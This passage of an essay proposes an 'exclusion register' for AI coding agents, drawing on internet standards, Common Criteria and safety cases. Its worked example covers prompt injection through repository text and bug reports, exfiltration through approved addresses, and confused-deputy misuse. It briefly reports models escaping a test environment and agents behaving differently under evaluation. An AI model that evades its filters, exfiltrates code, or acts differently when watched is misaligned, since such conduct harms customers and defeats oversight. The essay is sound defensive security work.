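Attackers sometimes use routes that threat models exclude, including against AI systems, but the evidence isn't enough to tell whether they use these routes more often than those in scope.

The most useful comparison for judging whether exclusions attract attackers is between two flaws in Ray. Both let outsiders run code, and criminals exploited both. Anyscale accepted the browser attack as a vulnerability and released a fix. It excluded the open job service, and for two years after the report, users had no version they could update to for protection. Attackers still exploited the browser flaw when it was in scope, but users could close it by updating.

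One pair of flaws is weak evidence, and the browser flaw may have been easier to fix without upsetting users. Still, the Lazarus case is consistent with the same explanation. Attackers seem to choose targets based on what they can gain and how easily they can reach them. An exclusion then affects how long the weakness stays open, because nobody at the vendor has a duty to fix it.

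## How to record and revisit an agent's exclusions

If an exclusion does harm mainly by leaving a weakness open for longer, developers need a way to notice when the exclusion is no longer safe. An exclusion register is a maintained list of exclusions, each with its reason, its owner and the events that should trigger a review. Current guidance for AI agents doesn't appear to recommend one, but product evaluators, safety engineers and people who write internet standards have each had to record parts of this information, with mixed results.

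### What internet standards have to state

RFC 3552, a set of guidelines by Rescorla and Korver, has applied to internet standards since 2003. Authors must describe which attacks are out of scope "(and why!)", which the protocol resists, and which it remains open to. They must also consider several attacks named in the guidelines, such as eavesdropping and replaying old messages, so they can't pick only convenient ones.

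Authors must also document what the security of any login method depends on. Rescorla and Korver gave the example of the old Unix password system, which was secure only as long as an attacker could not guess or obtain a password of at most eight characters. Its delays between login attempts helped only "to the extent that attackers are impatient". Readers can check whether such conditions hold in their own situation.

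Another rule requires authors to consider use across the whole internet without firewalls, even if only to justify leaving it out. Rescorla and Korver explained that protocols designed for closed networks often end up on the internet, that networks which look isolated may not be, and that insiders are already behind the firewall. The rule did not apply to Ray, which is not an internet standard, but Rescorla and Korver had described what would happen to its users 20 years in advance.

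TLS 1.2 shows the rule's value and its limits. Its designers, including Rescorla, excluded a small timing leak and gave their reason, as the guidelines require. The reason was wrong, but it gave other researchers a specific claim to test. However, the guidelines set no date for rechecking such claims, and the Lucky Thirteen attack disproved this one only after five years. A published RFC also never changes, so any correction has to go in a new document.

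It is hard to tell how well the rule has worked overall. More than fifteen years after it took effect, an internet draft by McFadden proposed examining the security sections of published standards, so that any revision of the guidelines could draw on data.

### The Windows 2000 certificate

The Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating the security of products. Evaluators accept as true a set of written assumptions about where and how customers will use the product. For some types of product, a document called a protection profile sets out these assumptions along with the security functions the product must have. The product also receives an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) from 1 to 7. As a message in the mailing-list discussion *Windows 2000 declared secure* explained, the level describes how rigorous the evaluation was, while the profile determines what the product has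 to do.

Microsoft announced in October 2002 that Windows 2000 had reached EAL4, and it "heavily touted" the certificate, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003). *Data Protection and Security*, a university course page from METU, quotes the profile behind the certificate, which describes itself as suitable for "an assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needs protection against "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security. The certificate was therefore little evidence of how Windows would withstand a determined attacker.

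The profile also described its intended setting as "moderate" risk. Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, called that word "very unfortunate". He thought the people behind the Common Criteria had drifted into "grade inflation" because they worried that assurance would look impossibly difficult. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, replied that Shapiro had the general idea but people often overstated what a rating claimed. Their views are compatible, since people can easily overstate a rating that sounds stronger than it is.

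Customers could have found the assumptions behind Windows 2000's EAL4 rating. Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation* describes guides that explained the intended operating environment, including one for ordinary users. But the assumptions were too long to fit in a headline with "EAL4". Intel similarly left the condition on its memory encryption in a note below a table.

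The assumptions did not change even after the Blaster worm spread between Windows computers across the internet in 2003, with no help from careless or hostile users. Two years later, TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) reported that Microsoft had used the same profile again for newer versions of Windows. The post advised readers to keep the profile's assumptions in mind when judging the new certificates.

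### What would defeat a safety claim

Safety engineers in fields such as nuclear power and railways write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Some also list defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a claim if true.

Suppose a developer claims that an agent can't send source code outside the company, because tests show that a network filter blocks unknown addresses. There are several ways to defeat this argument:

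- The claim may be false, because the agent can send data by a route that doesn't pass through the filter.
- The evidence may be unreliable, because the developer tested an older version of the filter.
- The evidence may be sound but insufficient, because one of the permitted addresses belongs to a website where anyone can read what the agent posts.

The developer then has to rule out each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. This demands more than listing assumptions, because an assumption such as "the filter works" gives nobody a reason to look at the permitted addresses. An accepted defeater also shows the developer what to watch for later.

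### What guidance for AI agents asks

The most detailed official guidance is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which CISA (2026) and four other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain released jointly on 1 May. In one of its invented scenarios, an assumption stops being true without anyone noticing. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents gradually come to trust the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the agent uses, which lets them change contracts and approve payments.

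The agencies ask organisations to carry out realistic threat modelling, define who owns the risk, arrange regular reviews by outsiders and update their risk models as attacks change. They also recommend testing agents with different tools, models and levels of access. These practices provide most of what a register needs, but the agencies do not ask organisations to list what their threat models leave out, or say which changes should reopen an earlier decision.

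For the threats themselves, the agencies refer readers to OWASP's lists of risks and to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. They caution that OWASP's 2025 list and ATLAS focus on language models and may miss attacks unique to agents. Such catalogues can help a team find attacks it overlooked, but the team still has to record which attacks it decided not to handle.

NIST's work on agents is less complete. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), a taxonomy that now concentrates on attacks on agents and is open for comment until 18 December. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things, which could help developers describe an exclusion precisely. NIST also plans to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to single agents and to groups of agents.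 On the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), both are still only proposed. (An executive order in September told US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".)

Some organisations that advised NIST warned that "static or infrequently updated frameworks" would struggle to keep pace with agents, in comments summarised in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. Their warning was about standards, but it applies at least as strongly to a developer's own threat model, since a developer can give an agent a new tool in an afternoon.

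### What the register contains

A register could combine these requirements with fields that address failures in the eight cases. This combination is a proposal that nobody seems to have tested. In the table, "added" marks what doesn't come from the standards, guidance or safety practice described above.

| Field | What it records | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The attack, attacker or condition that the design leaves out | Rescorla and Korver |
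| Reason | Why the design leaves it out | Rescorla and Korver |
| Evidence | Dated tests or facts that support the reason | Safety cases |
| Who carries the risk | The people who suffer if the exclusion fails | Adapted from Rescorla and Korver, who ask authors to describe the risk left to users and operators |
| What depends on it | Features, promises and other entries that would fail too | Added |
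| Owner | The person who must act if something changes | Australian Signals Directorate for the system; an owner for each exclusion is added |
| Warning signs | Observations that would cast doubt on the exclusion | Adapted from safety-case defeaters |
| Review events | Changes that require a review before they take effect | Added, using changes that the Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing |
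| Expiry date | When the exclusion lapses unless someone renews it | Added |

The dependencies field would have helped with Microsoft's Shielded Virtual Machines, which relied on a boundary that Microsoft did not promise to defend. An expiry date might have prompted someone to recheck the timing leak in TLS 1.2, though a reviewer could easily have repeated the original mistake.

Some projects already revisit their exclusions without a formal register. SLSA's maintainers did so while preparing a new version, Chromium's developers after Spectre, and OpenClaw's developers as reports came in. Only SLSA's review followed the project's own schedule rather than responding to attacks or reports.

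### A worked example

Suppose a small company sells invoicing software and gives its only programmer, Hanna, a coding agent. The agent runs in a sandbox on her laptop. It can edit one private repository, run tests and install packages from an approved registry. A network filter blocks all other connections except the one to the company that provides the model. Hanna reviews every change before it goes into the product. The company's register has five entries, shown here in shortened form:

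| Exclusion | Reason | Who carries the risk | Owner | Review event | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware already running under Hanna's account | No application can resist it | The company and its customers | Director | The agent moves to another machine | 12 months |
| Hostile text that affects the code the agent writes | No known method makes a model reliably ignore it | Customers who run the code | Director | A new tool, model or reviewer | 3 months |
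| A malicious release of an approved package that is more than a week old and has genuine provenance | The company can't inspect every package, and others usually find malicious releases sooner | The company and its customers | Hanna | A malicious release of a popular package goes unnoticed for a week | 6 months |
| One user of the agent harming another | There is only one user | Nobody at present | Director | A second person can instruct the agent | 12 months |
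| An observer learning about the work from encrypted traffic | The work is not secret enough to justify the delay | The company | Hanna | The agent starts work on a confidential project | 12 months |

The entry on hostile text is the hardest to write well. A first attempt might be "Prompt injection is out of scope because the model will refuse malicious instructions." This excludes far too much, including theft of the whole repository. It also relies on the model to refuse. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that filings to NIST explicitly rejected "the model will refuse" as a control, and that Perplexity, Elastic, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum all wanted at least one deterministic layer of enforcement outside the model.

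The sentence also can't be checked, because it doesn't say which instructions the model will refuse or how often. A better entry separates what the company gives up from what it still promises, and bases the promise on things that someone can test:

| Field | Rewritten entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | We do not try to stop text in the repository or in packages from affecting the code the agent writes. We do undertake to stop the agent from connecting to unapproved addresses, or changing the product without Hanna's approval. |
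| Reason | No known method makes a model reliably ignore hostile text. |
| Evidence | On 1 December 2026, the filter blocked test connections to 20 unapproved addresses. In a trial, Hanna found nine of ten faults planted in the agent's changes. |
| Who carries the risk | Customers, who would run any faulty code that Hanna missed. |
| What depends on it | The agent's permission to work unattended overnight, and the company's promise that a person reviews every change. |
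| Owner | The director, who answers to the customers. |
| Warning signs | The filter blocks an unexpected connection. The agent edits files unrelated to its task. Hanna approves long changes within a few minutes. |
| Review events | The agent gets a new tool, a new model or a new source of text, or someone else starts approving changes. |
| Expiry date | 1 March 2027. After that, the agent can't work unattended until someone repeats the tests. |

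The entry deliberately includes unflattering evidence. If Hanna missed one planted fault in ten, hostile text could sometimes get a fault into the product, and the director has to decide whether customers should bear that risk. The vague version would have hidden the need for this decision. The entry also has a weakness, because the 20 blocked addresses are not evidence about whether data could leave through an approved one.

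### When the agent changes

Three ordinary changes affect the register differently. The company might let the agent read and answer bug reports on a public website, replace the agent's model with a newer one, or bring in a contractor, Joel, to work on part of the repository using the same agent.

| Exclusion | Public bug reports | New model | Second user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | Stands | Stands | Review if the agent moves to a shared machine |
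| Hostile text | Promise fails | Repeat the tests | Decide who may approve changes |
| Approved packages | Stands | Check which packages it chooses | Stands |
| One user harming another | Review, because strangers can now address the agent | Stands | Fails |
| Encrypted traffic | Review, because the new tool may make the traffic easier to recognise | Review if the new model streams its output differently | Stands |

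Until now, the agent could read private code and might encounter hostile text in a package, but it had few ways to send anything out. The new tool for public bug reports lets any stranger write to the agent and gives the agent a public place to post. This completes the "lethal trifecta" that the Model Context Protocol maintainers warned about. The bug report website is now an approved address, so the network filter would not stop the agent from posting private code there.

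The director should therefore review the entry before anyone turns the tool on. The company could make the tool read-only, so that the agent drafts replies and Hanna posts them, or it could use a separate agent for bug reports that has no access to the private repository. Hanna would then have to be careful when passing information between the two agents, since a bug report copied into a request could still carry a hostile instruction.

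The entry's evidence came from the old model and may not hold for the new one. A better model may resist hostile text more often, but it might also write longer or more convincing changes, and Hanna might then miss more than one fault in ten. A more capable model might also find a way around the filter that the old one never tried. In July, OpenAI's models found a way out of an isolated test environment. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them, so even a good result in the repeated tests would leave some doubt.

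The single-user exclusion was sound until Joel arrived, but it fails once he can instruct the agent. The agent can access the whole repository, while Joel should see only part of it. He could ask the agent about files he isn't allowed to open, perhaps without realising that it shouldn't answer. The agencies use the term "confused deputy" for cases where someone with few permissions gets a more privileged agent to act for them.

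The company could give Joel his own agent with his own permissions, or accept that its users are not protected from each other, as OpenClaw's developers did for teams whose members trust one another. The second option might be reasonable for two permanent employees but seems less so for a contractor. Either way, someone has to decide whether Joel may approve changes, because the promise to customers depends on careful review by a person.

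### How long a set of assumptions lasts

Most designs rest on several assumptions, and the chance that all of them hold is lower than the chance for any one. Suppose a design depends on ten assumptions, each 95% likely to hold for a year. If they are independent, meaning that the failure of one makes no other failure more or less likely, then

*P*(all hold) = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If an agent's threat model rests on ten independent assumptions, each 95% likely to hold for the year, there is about a 40% chance that at least one fails. For all ten to have a 95% chance of holding, each would have to be about 99.5% likely to hold.

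More frequent reviews shorten the time during which a failed assumption goes unnoticed, though they do not make the assumptions any safer. If an assumption is equally likely to fail at any point in the year, a failure goes unnoticed for an average of six months with annual reviews and about six weeks with quarterly ones.

Treating the assumptions as independent is doubtful, because one event can break several at once. In the worked example, adding a public website lets strangers reach the agent and also gives the agent a channel to the outside. A flaw in the sandbox could undermine every entry that relies on it. Failures are also linked because an attacker who gets past one protection will usually try the next.

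If the ten assumptions may not be independent, their 95% figures only place the chance that all of them hold for the year between 50% and 95%. It is 50% if no two ever fail in the same year, because the ten 5% chances of failure then add up. It is 95% if they always fail together.

Shared causes usually make the overall figure look better and the worst case much worse. Suppose there is a 3% chance of an event that breaks all ten assumptions, and that the remaining failures are independent, with each assumption still 95% likely to hold overall. Then

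*P*(all hold) = 0.97 × (0.95 / 0.97)¹⁰ ≈ 0.79

This is better than 60%. But the chance that all ten fail together is now at least 3%, whereas under full independence it would be about one in ten trillion. A developer who relies on several layers of defence should worry more about that 3% than about the overall figure, because the layers are only useful if some survive when others fail. The register's dependencies field can help find such shared causes, since several entries may list the same sandbox or reviewer.

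The 95% figure is also invented. Nobody seems to have measured how often exclusions hold for a year, so a team that entered its own percentages in a register would mostly be guessing. The calculation is a reason to review all the exclusions regularly, but it is a poor estimate of breach risk because an assumption can fail without anyone exploiting it.

### The costs of keeping a register

At half an hour per review, reviewing five entries every quarter takes ten hours a year. Fifty entries would take a hundred hours, which a small team might reasonably refuse to spend. Jarvis observed that Common Criteria protection profiles took a lot of time and effort and had not caught on as their creators probably expected.

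A team can save time by not recording exclusions that no foreseeable change would affect. For example, it doesn't need to check every three months whether attackers can try all 2^128 AES keys. The exclusions most worth recording are those an ordinary product decision could overturn, especially if that would harm someone outside the company.

Paperwork can also create false confidence. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as a box-ticking exercise. A careful safety case would have revealed the danger. A register has the same weakness if the people writing it assume from the start that their exclusions are fine.

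Disclosure is a more limited problem, because attackers gain little from most exclusions. Some fields of a register are more sensitive, though. An intruder could use a list of warning signs to learn which behaviour to avoid, and test results may reveal which attacks nearly worked. The company in the example could publish the statement of each exclusion, the reason for it and who carries the risk, so that customers know what they are relying on, and keep the other fields internal.

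Rescorla and Korver reproduced a similar debate about whether mail servers should announce which software version they run. Announcements help engineers find faults but may also help attackers. Supporters argued that securing a server was far better than hoping that hiding its identity would protect it. This argument is weaker for exclusions with no known fix, since the developer can't secure the system instead. But users need the information most in those cases, because they may be able to avoid the risk by giving the agent less access.

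The most likely failure is that nobody reads the register. The Windows 2000 assumptions were public but had little effect on how people understood the certificate. A register would be harder to ignore if software enforced parts of it. For example, the harness could keep a new tool disabled until the owner had reviewed the affected entries, and could withdraw the agent's permission to work unattended when an entry expired. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends something similar for agents' identities, with organisations keeping a registry of trusted agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and denying access to any that are missing from it.

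Enforcing expiry dates could stop useful work the night before a deadline, and someone will then want to extend an entry's expiry date without repeating the tests. The harness could require a new test result before accepting a later date, which would at least make a careless renewal take some effort. This wouldn't ensure that the test was a good one, so a person who understands the agent has to read the entry from time to time.
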